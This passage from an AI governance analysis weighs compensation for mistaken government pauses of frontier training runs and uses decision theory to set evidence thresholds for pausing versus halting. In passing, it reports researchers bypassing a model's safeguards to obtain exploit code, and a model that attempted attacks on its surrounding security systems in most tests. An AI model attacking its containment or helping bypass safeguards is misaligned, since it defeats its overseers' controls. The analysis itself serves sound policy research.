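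The settlement paid for a permanent exit, so it is not a precedent for paying for a provisional pause. The moratorium cases are closer precedents, and they favour companies that challenge an order immediately. The FRONTIER Act would make that difficult because it delays court review of provisional orders. Congress could fix this by letting a developer preserve its claim with a written objection.

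### Investment treaties

Many countries have signed treaties that let a foreign investor take a government to arbitration. The treaties require payment for expropriation, including regulation with much the same effect as seizing property. Arbitrators usually require the loss to be lasting.

Canada banned exports of PCBs, a toxic waste, for about 16 months from November 1995, which stopped the American company S.D. Myers from treating Canadian waste in Ohio. A tribunal ruled in 2000 that the ban was not expropriation because it had only delayed the company's opportunity. The company still received about C$6 million because Canada had favoured its own waste firms.

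A temporary measure can sometimes count as expropriation. Egypt had to compensate Wena Hotels after a state company seized two of its hotels and kept them for about a year. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), the tribunal accepted that a temporary measure could qualify if an investment's success depended on doing certain things at specific moments. An AI developer could make that argument, since a model that is a few months late may face a stronger rival. The developer would still have to show that it lost most of the value of its investment, which a 30-day pause is unlikely to cause.

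Treaties also protect only foreign investors, so an American company could not use one against the United States. The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other.

### Whether anyone asked for money in 2026

The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how hard it can be to decide whether a pause was unfounded. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. By that account the order was a false alarm. But Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, so officials could reply that the order had led to a fix. An independent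 panel would have had to choose between these views before awarding compensation.

Public accounts of the episode mention no claim for money against the government. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because the order had cut off its developers in Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company asked the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with nothing to block.

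Legion would have struggled to get compensation anyway. In 1918 the US government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, so a customer, Omnia, did not get the cheap steel it had a contract to buy. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing because it had taken the steel, not the contract. A business that loses access to a paused model is in a similar position.

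Anthropic made concessions to end the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed commitments to detect and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic also promised a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. It reportedly offered partial refunds to customers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026, citing Forbes). A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may not want to seek compensation from it, so compensation that depends on suing would seldom reach a developer.

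### Arguments over paying

Supporters of compensation argue that an authority will make fewer mistakes if it has to pay for them. Officials who can impose a $450 million loss at no cost to themselves have little financial reason to finish a review quickly. Compensation changes this only if the payment affects the people who make the decision. In the United States, a central fund pays most court judgments against federal agencies, so the agency at fault often keeps its budget intact. Publishing the cost of each mistaken pause might influence officials more, because it would embarrass them.

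Compensation could also make developers more willing to report warning signs. Farming offers a precedent. When bird flu reaches a poultry farm, the US Department of Agriculture pays for the healthy birds it orders destroyed but not for those that have already died of the disease, so a farmer who reports early gets more. It doesn't pay for the months when the barns stand empty. A developer that notices an ambiguous test result faces a similar choice between reporting it and hoping it means nothing.

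Payment can also encourage bad reports, since a developer could collect money for stopping a disappointing run that it wanted to abandon anyway. Paying well below the full loss would discourage this, as would having an auditor check the training records.

The fairness argument for compensation is that a pause protects everyone, so everyone should share its cost. The Supreme Court made this point in 1960, writing that some burdens "should be borne by the public as a whole". But the developer would have kept most of the profit from the run, and it chose to build something whose safety was hard to establish. The FDA does not compensate drug companies for clinical holds, and they keep developing drugs. Taxpayers would reasonably ask why AI companies deserve better terms. Partial payment seems fairer than full compensation or none, because the pause protected the public from uncertainty that the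 developer created.

The main objection to compensation is that it would make regulators too cautious. In the earlier example, where 2% of runs are dangerous, a quick test raises about 5.4 false alarms for each justified pause. If every false alarm lasted 30 days and cost $450 million, full repayment would come to about $2.4 billion for each dangerous run stopped. That may be a good price for preventing a catastrophe, but a small authority could not afford it and would wait for stronger evidence. The central treasury should therefore pay instead. Officials would then have less reason to avoid unfounded pauses, but an authority that is afraid to act seems a worse problem. If reviewers cleared every false alarm on day 7, the cost for each dangerous run stopped would fall to about $570 million.

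Without compensation, the risk of an unfounded pause may discourage developers from doing research or releasing models. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that orders like the one in June would have a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue. Some hesitation is desirable if a model might be dangerous, but it is wasteful if the developer mainly fears an arbitrary decision. Clear rules on when a pause can start would address that fear more directly than compensation would.

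A court would also find the loss hard to measure, as the June order illustrates. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, estimates Anthropic's prospects before and after the order. The central forecast for annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, while the central estimate of the company's market value rose from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion because SpaceX had sold its shares at a high price. The order mainly affected the low end of the range for market value, which fell from $750 billion to $627 billion and recovered to about $720 billion once the order was lifted. These are one forecaster's estimates, but a judge awarding damages would not have much firmer evidence. Even the cost of hardware is disputable, because rental prices for the same chip varied more than eightfold in March 2026.

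A fixed daily rate of compensation, set before any alarm is raised, avoids most of the dispute over how much a developer lost. It would overpay some developers and underpay others, but they would know the rate in advance and would not need years of litigation to collect the money.

### Five options and one false alarm

Suppose an authority completely stops a run for 30 days, and the independent panel then finds that a faulty test caused the alarm. In the low case, the developer has lost $300 million on idle hardware and $150 million from the delay to its next model. In the high case, the losses are $1.68 billion and $1.65 billion.

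| Option | Who pays | Payment, low case | Payment, high case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full repayment | Taxpayers | $450 million | $3.33 billion | Nobody can reliably value the delay |
| Idle hardware only | Taxpayers | $300 million | $1.68 billion | Developers may leave chips idle that customers would rent |
| Fund | All frontier developers | $300 million | $1.68 billion | Careful developers subsidise careless ones |
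| Insurance | An insurer, from the developer's premiums | Up to the policy limit | Up to the policy limit | Insurers have little experience from which to set a price |
| Equal treatment | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing | One mistake stops several companies |

The table is based on a fund that covers only idle hardware. If five developers each tested 20 runs a year and 2% of the runs were dangerous, the quick test would cause about ten false alarms a year in total. At 30 days each and $10 million a day, the fund would pay out about $2.9 billion, or nearly $590 million per developer. With a second independent test in the first week, the total would fall to about $910 million. The fund would spread the industry's losses without reducing them. It could charge more to developers with frequent alarms, but that would give them a reason to hide warning signs, which compensation is supposed to discourage.

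One advantage of insurance is that insurers would inspect a developer's safety practices before selling it a policy. A pause might be insurable even though Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), because a pause is a much smaller and more predictable loss. Ordinary business interruption policies would probably not help, because they usually require physical damage, and American insurers won most of the lawsuits over Covid closures on that ground. A special policy could pay a fixed sum per day once the panel declared a false alarm, but it would be affordable only if pauses were rare. If a developer expected two 30-day false alarms a year, its annual premium would have to exceed its expected loss, which is $900 million in the low case.

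Equal treatment costs the public nothing and addresses the loss that is hardest to prove, which is a company falling behind its rivals. Unequal treatment was also the main complaint in June. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department, wrote in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no similar controls. Anthropic asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Equal treatment would also discourage a company from making a false complaint about a rival, because its own run would stop too.

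If an authority paused four developers over one faulty test, the total loss in the low case would be $1.8 billion instead of $450 million, and the pause would reduce the American lead over China. Pausing rival developers makes sense when the evidence also applies to their models, for example because they share a training method or fail the same test. The authority should therefore run the test on rival models in the first week, and either pause those that fail or publicly explain why it did not pause them.

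For the pauses that still turn out to be mistaken, a modest payment for hardware seems the best of the paid options. The government could pay half the rental price of the paused chips from day 8, at a rate fixed in advance. For the 30-day false alarm, it would pay $115 million in the low case (23 days at $5 million) and $644 million in the high case. The developer would bear most of the loss, and the unpaid first week would give reviewers a reason to clear obvious mistakes quickly. Because the rate would not depend on whether the chips were busy, the developer would also gain by renting them to customers. But a company with full customer demand and a run it no longer wanted could make $115 million from a false alarm, so the auditor would have to check the training records before payment.

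A developer that withheld access from the reviewers should get no compensation, and neither should one whose model had the dangerous ability, even if training restarted under better safeguards, as Astra's did. Pauses that lapse without a finding are harder to settle. A developer that cooperated fully should probably receive the same rate, because otherwise an authority could avoid paying by never finishing its review.

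### Who would pay under an international agreement

An international agreement has no money of its own unless its members create a fund, and a fund of the usual size would be too small. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year. At the low estimate, a single unfounded 30-day pause would cost about as much.

The simplest rule is that each government compensates companies on its own territory. This needs no common fund, but it lets a country push for pauses on foreign training runs without paying anything when it is wrong. If the agreement let governments request a pause, the requesting government could instead deposit money in escrow first, as a private party does under Rule 65(c). The panel would release the deposit to the developer if it found a false alarm. Poorer countries would need to deposit less,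 or only rich ones could afford to raise a concern. A refund would also have to be likely enough that governments with honest suspicions still came forward.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the technical body would order the pause, so there might be no requesting government to bill. But if the United States or China chose not to veto a pause on one of its own companies, it would have little basis for billing anyone else, and its taxpayers or the company should bear the loss.

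Governments could also compensate each other without money. Under WTO rules, a country that restricts imports to protect a struggling industry is supposed to offer its trading partners something in return, such as lower tariffs on other goods. In an agreement that capped the computing power of training runs, a developer whose run was stopped by mistake could receive a temporary increase in its cap, enough to recover the lost weeks. The increase would let the developer train faster than the agreement's usual safety limit allows, so it should apply only to the run that the panel had just cleared.

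## Does a short pause justify acting on weaker evidence?

The case for a two-stage halt is that a short pause is less disruptive than a lasting halt, so an authority should need less evidence to order the pause. Simple decision theory supports this if the review is informative, the pause reliably ends, and the feared harm could occur during the weeks the review takes.

### The bar for a lasting halt

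Suppose an authority can only halt a training run for good or let it continue. Let p be the probability that the run is dangerous, H the cost of halting a harmless run, and L the loss from letting a dangerous run continue. Halting wastes H with probability 1 − p, and continuing loses L with probability p. Halting is therefore the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as

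p > H / (H + L).

If H is 100 and L is 900, the bar is 100 / 1,000, or 10%. The units don't matter, because only the ratio of H to L affects the result. If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a mistaken halt, the authority should stop a run even when it is nearly 90% likely to be harmless. A "more likely than not" standard would be right only if the two mistakes were equally bad.

The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow gives everyday examples of this reasoning in *Multistage Adjudication* (2013). A 30% chance of rain may justify carrying an umbrella, but nobody would cancel a trip to a best friend's wedding without being almost certain that the wedding was off.

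### Adding a pause and a review

Now suppose the authority can pause the run and review it before deciding. Four more quantities matter:

- K is the cost of pausing a harmless run until the review ends.
- q is the share of dangerous runs that the review catches.
- f is the share of harmless runs that the review wrongly confirms as dangerous.
- r is the further chance that a pause on a harmless run never ends, although nobody has confirmed a halt.

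Pausing a dangerous run saves q × L on average. Pausing a harmless one costs K, plus the full H if the run never restarts, which happens with probability f + r. Pausing is better than leaving the run alone when

p > (K + (f + r)H) / (K + (f + r)H + qL).

| Case (H = 100, L = 900, K = 2) | q | f | r | Bar for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good review, and the pause always ends | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | 7 / 727, about 1% |
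| Good review, but one harmless pause in five never ends | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 27 / 747, about 3.6% |
| Review no better than a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 52 / 502, about 10% |

If the review is good, the authority expects to lose only 7 by pausing a harmless run, compared with 100 from a lasting halt. The pause itself accounts for 2 and the chance of a wrong verdict for 5. Pausing still avoids four-fifths of the loss from a dangerous run, so the authority can pause when the probability of danger is about a tenth of what a lasting halt would require.

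If one in five mistaken pauses never ends, the expected loss from a mistaken pause rises from 7 to 27. The pause itself still accounts for only 2, so the authority's main risk is that a temporary pause becomes permanent.

If the review is no more accurate than a coin toss, it stops half the dangerous runs and half the harmless ones. The authority could do the same by picking runs at random, without the losses caused by the pause. The probability of danger needed to justify a pause therefore returns to 10%, or slightly more because of those losses.

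The same result is simpler when stated as odds. A lasting halt requires odds of danger of at least H to L, here 1 to 9. Adding a pause and a review multiplies the required odds by (K/H + f + r) / q, which is about one-eleventh in the best case above.

Pausing is also a poor choice when the evidence is already strong, because a review that misses a fifth of dangerous runs is a weak safeguard. With the best-case numbers, the authority should leave a run alone when p is below 1%, pause it between 1% and 34%, and impose an immediate lasting halt above 34%. With the coin-toss review, pausing is never the best choice.

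The statistician Abraham Wald developed this kind of rule during the Second World War to test military supplies. After each test, the inspector accepts the batch if the evidence so far has crossed one limit, rejects it if the evidence has crossed the other, and otherwise tests another item. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer tests on average.

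In the earlier example where 2% of runs are dangerous, a run that fails one quick test has a 15.5% chance of being dangerous, which is between the two limits. A second failure raises that chance above the upper limit, and the authority halts the run. If the run passes the second test instead, the chance falls back to 2%, which still justifies a third test. If it passes that one too, the chance falls to 0.2%, and the authority lets the run continue.

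Wald's rule assumes that tests are independent and cost the same, and that no harm occurs between them. But tests of AI models can share flaws and take anywhere from an afternoon to two months.

Kaplow asks a similar question about legal proceedings, where an official must decide at each stage whether to drop a case or continue it. For rules about future conduct, such as licensing and merger approval, he finds that continuing is worthwhile if the expected gain from later prohibiting something harmful exceeds the expected loss from wrongly prohibiting something harmless, plus the cost of the extra stage. More evidence has value only if it could change the decision.

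Kaplow also disputes the common assumption that each stage should require more proof than the last. By the final stage, the costs of the earlier ones have already been incurred, so the decision-maker should ignore them. Starting a process can therefore require more evidence than finishing it. Suppose a pause costs 25 and the review catches only 60% of dangerous runs while wrongly confirming 40% of harmless ones. The probability of danger needed to start the pause is then 10.7%, while the probability needed for a lasting halt is still 10%. In that case the authority should decide at once on the evidence it has.

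If reviewers confirm nearly every provisional halt, the decision to pause is in effect the final one, and it needs about as much evidence as a final decision would.

Some procedures allow a quick decision in only one direction. A grand jury, for example, can refuse to indict someone but can't convict them. *Abbreviated Judgments and Asymmetries* finds that such lopsided rules can be best when one answer is much more likely from the start, or when one kind of mistake is much worse. For AI pauses these two reasons conflict, because most flagged runs may be harmless but missing a dangerous run is worse than pausing a harmless one. A provisional pause eases the conflict by making the quick stop temporary.

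The main omission from these formulas is how developers would react. Kaplow notes that the prospect of a ban discourages companies from developing useful drugs as well as dangerous ones. A developer that expects a pause at a 1% chance of danger might train more carefully, or it might test less. When Kaplow allows for such reactions in *Optimal Multistage Adjudication*, the best rule for the early stages differs in kind from the rule for the last one, so a single percentage is a simplification.

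### When the review would happen anyway

The formula for a pause compares it with leaving the run alone, but the authority could often review the run while training continues. In that case, the only benefit of pausing is preventing harm during the review.

Let w be the share of L that would fall inside the review window, and k the share of a lasting halt's cost that the pause imposes, so that k = K/H. Pausing during the review is worthwhile when

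p > kH / (kH + wL).

If w and k are equal, they cancel, and the bar is H / (H + L) again. Suppose a pause costs 2% as much as a lasting halt, and 2% of the harm would occur during the review. The bar is then 2 / (2 + 18), or 10%, the same as for a lasting halt, because the pause costs less but prevents proportionally less harm.

A short pause therefore justifies acting on weaker evidence only if w is larger than k. If 20% of the harm would fall inside the window, the threshold drops to about 1%. If only 0.5% would, the threshold rises to 31%, and the authority needs stronger evidence for a short pause than for a lasting halt.

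Two complications make this condition harder to satisfy. First, the review may miss a dangerous run, in which case the pause only postpones the harm. If the review misses a fifth of dangerous runs, w must be at least a quarter larger than k. Second, a pause on a harmless run may never be lifted. If this happens to one paused harmless run in five, the expected loss from pausing rises from 2% to 22% of the loss from a halt, so more than 22% of the harm would have to fall inside the window.

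How much harm would happen during the review depends on the danger. In its account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI distinguishes people misusing the model from the model taking unauthorised actions on its own, and notes that unauthorised actions can happen during internal development as well as after release. If a model is three months from release and the review takes one month, almost no misuse would happen during the review unless somebody stole the model, so the authority could let training continue and hold back the release.

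The calculation is different for unauthorised actions. Suppose the model has three months of RL left and the risk is the same every day. A 30-day pause for review would then cover a third of the remaining risk and cost about 8% as much as a one-year halt, so the bar is 2.7%. Cutting off internet access might cost a tenth as much as the pause and prevent half the harm, which would lower the bar to about 0.5%.

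Judges know this situation well, because a trial follows whether or not they grant a preliminary injunction. The federal appeals judge Richard Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, reduced their task to a formula. A small maker of surgical staplers had cut off its distributor, and a trial judge had ordered it to honour the contract until trial. Posner wrote that a judge should grant such an order only if

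P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd,

where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning must therefore face more than one and a half times as much harm as the defendant.

This formula resembles the rule for a lasting halt, but it counts only harms that the final judgment can't repair. In practice, those are mostly harms done before the trial ends, so the formula is closer to the review-window condition. It may explain why courts require nearly as much evidence for a two-week restraining order as for a longer injunction. The shorter order burdens the defendant less, but it also protects the plaintiff for less time.

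The law professor John Leubsdorf had already argued in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1978 that judges should minimise the irreparable loss of legal rights that a hasty decision might cause. Posner made the trade-off explicit. He did not offer the formula as a new legal standard and acknowledged that judges usually can't quantify its terms. In the case he was deciding, nobody had estimated the distributor's loss, and estimates of its unsold stock ranged from $10 million to almost $30 million.

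Other judges were unenthusiastic about the formula. Judge Will, concurring in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, called it "intellectually diverting" and reported criticism that it came close to abolishing trial judges' discretion. Mullenix's *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* has a part titled "The Short Happy Life of Formula Posner".

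Posner also considered the distributor's $5 million bond, because it would pay for some of the harm from a mistaken order. By the same reasoning, reliable compensation for unfounded pauses would justify ordering them on weaker evidence. This reasoning holds for the developer's losses, but compensation would not recover the computing time that society loses while the chips stand idle.

### Learning before an irreversible step

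In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed a separate economic argument for waiting, which applies to decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Building destroys the wild land for good, while waiting keeps both options open. The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

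In the earlier example, a run with a 5% chance of being dangerous has an expected loss of 45 if it continues and 95 if it is halted. An authority that had to choose now would let it continue. A pause with the good review lowers the expected loss to about 16. That is 29 less than continuing without a pause, even though the evidence so far favours continuing over halting.

Training fits this theory imperfectly. A developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, so another month of training is easier to undo than cutting down a forest. The irreversible events are the model's escape, theft or release. A pause can also do irreversible damage, for example if it makes a company lose its lead.

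Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, also points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not the development goes ahead. That assumption fails if nobody tests the paused model, and some dangers may appear only in a more capable model.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both by waiting and by scaling a technology up. It compares rules for a company whose interests differ from society's and which may know more than the regulator. The rule with the best worst-case guarantee is a cap on how far the technology can grow in each period, adjusted as evidence arrives. It is also the only rule of this kind that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

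This is a reason to restart a run in steps rather than make an all-or-nothing decision after a full stop. But the model has no rival developers, and it treats a technology as simply good or bad.

### Trying real values

The value of 900 for L was an illustration. The table compares a loss of $1 billion, the minimum property damage that the FRONTIER Act counts as catastrophic, with a loss of $100 billion. It uses the earlier estimates of $15 million and $111 million a day for a full stop, treats a lasting halt as a one-year stop, and assumes the good review.

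| Loss from a dangerous run | Cost of a full stop | Bar for a lasting halt | Bar for a 30-day pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Low | 85% | 47% |
| $1 billion | High | 98% | 87% |
| $100 billion | Low | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| $100 billion | High | 29% | 6.3% |

If the possible harm is only the bill's minimum, weak evidence doesn't justify pausing a whole training run, even for 30 days. Putting a value on deaths would raise L and lower the probability needed to justify a pause, but a 1% chance would still be enough only for dangers far larger than that minimum. For smaller dangers, an authority should use cheaper restrictions.

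The table probably overstates the cost of a lasting halt, since a developer would move its chips to other work within a year. If only the delay counted, the bar in the low case for a $100 billion loss would be 1.8% for a lasting halt and 0.7% for a 30-day pause with idle chips. The pause would still need less evidence, but its advantage would shrink from about sixfold to less than threefold.

It is realistic to assume a good review for hacking, where a working attack settles whether the model has the capability. A small biology trial may be closer to a coin toss, in which case a pause needs nearly as much evidence as a halt. Slow, unclear tests therefore weaken the case for pausing on less evidence in the area where the feared loss may be greatest.

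Overruns matter less than they seem to if the pause eventually ends. With the original numbers, a pause that lasts three times its planned length raises the bar only from 1% to 1.5%. If half of harmless pauses never ended, the bar would be 7.3%, and if 73% never ended, a pause would have no advantage over a lasting halt. Many temporary bans that overrun eventually end, so r should be lower than the rate of overruns.

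The Astra case also shows that "dangerous" and "harmless" are too crude as categories, since OpenAI confirmed the model's hacking ability and still restarted the large run under stricter security. The company had built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. A review that ends in a safe restart avoids much of L without incurring H, which makes a pause more valuable than the formulas imply.

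The cost of Astra's pause is harder to judge. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure.

### Objections

Nobody knows p or L. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers a 75%, 25%, 10% or 5% chance of catastrophe, and the median estimates in surveys it cites are 5% to 10%. Those figures cover a whole period of very rapid AI progress or longer, so they are of little use for estimating the risk from any single run.

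The comparison between a pause and a lasting halt holds despite this objection, because the factor that lowers the required odds doesn't include L. Whatever L is, a pause that causes little disruption and has a good review needs about one-eleventh of the odds that a halt does. But the objection does show that the formula can't set an exact legal threshold. An official who assumes a large enough L can justify pausing anything, so the law should specify test results instead of a probability.

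One worry is abuse, since an official who can act on a 1% chance of danger can find a pretext against almost any developer. Suppose honest orders concern runs with a 15.5% chance of danger. With the good review, each honest order gains about 106 in the units above, and each baseless order loses 7. The power would be worth having even with 15 baseless orders for every honest one.

If one harmless pause in five never ended, pausing would break even at about three. If the reviewers confirmed whatever the official wanted, the loss from a baseless order would be 102, and one baseless order for every honest one would nearly cancel the benefit. The argument therefore holds if officials abuse only the trigger, but not if the review is abused.

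Rivals also gain ground during a pause. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before a follower overtakes it. The model assumes a 12-month catch-up time, so this result isn't independent evidence. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, attributes a similar estimate to the AI Futures Project.

If losing the lead is the main drawback of a halt, a 30-day pause uses up about a twelfth of that lead. K is then about 8 instead of 2, and the bar rises to 1.8%. If there were an even chance that a rival would build an equally dangerous model anyway, the bar would be 18% for a lasting halt and 1.9% for a pause. The possibility of such a rival is a much stronger objection to lasting halts than to short pauses. It rules out a pause only if the rival is certain to cause the same harm, and then a halt isn't worth ordering either.

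A dangerous model may already exist when the pause begins. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, distinguishes the risk of having a model in use, which builds up each month, from the risk of training a stronger one. A training pause stops only the second. If the existing model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each month, the cumulative risk over a year-long pause is still about 11%.

In the formula for a pause, this reduces the loss that stopping can prevent. If half of L comes from the model that already exists, the threshold rises from 1% to 1.9%, and if nine-tenths does, it rises to 8.9%. So the objection usually only raises the threshold. When almost all the danger comes from the existing model, the authority should restrict its use instead of its training.

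Supporters can reply that a pause also gives safety researchers time to reduce later dangers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) weighs this benefit against continued exposure to the existing model. Its figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgement of what a much broader safety regime would achieve. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that put all its computing into safety research would halve the danger from later models in 2.9 months, so 30 days would cut it by about a fifth. That would be a large benefit from a short pause, but nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

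Many short pauses can add up to a halt. With the good review, the bar for pausing reaches 10% once the total loss from pausing a harmless run is 75% of the loss from halting it. If the halt would last a year, about nine 30-day pauses reach that level. An authority that judged each pause separately could approve all nine, because each loss would look small.

Even a cleared run could qualify for another pause. If a run has a 15.5% chance of being dangerous and the good review clears it, the chance is still 3.7%, since the review misses a fifth of dangerous runs. That is above the 1% bar, so the authority could apparently justify pausing it again the next day. But a second pause is justified only if its review could catch what the first one missed. If the same panel repeated the same tests, the second pause would be as disruptive as the first and reveal almost nothing. Without a rule requiring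 new evidence, this objection defeats the argument for the low bar, because a series of short pauses could stop a run for as long as a halt without the evidence a halt requires.
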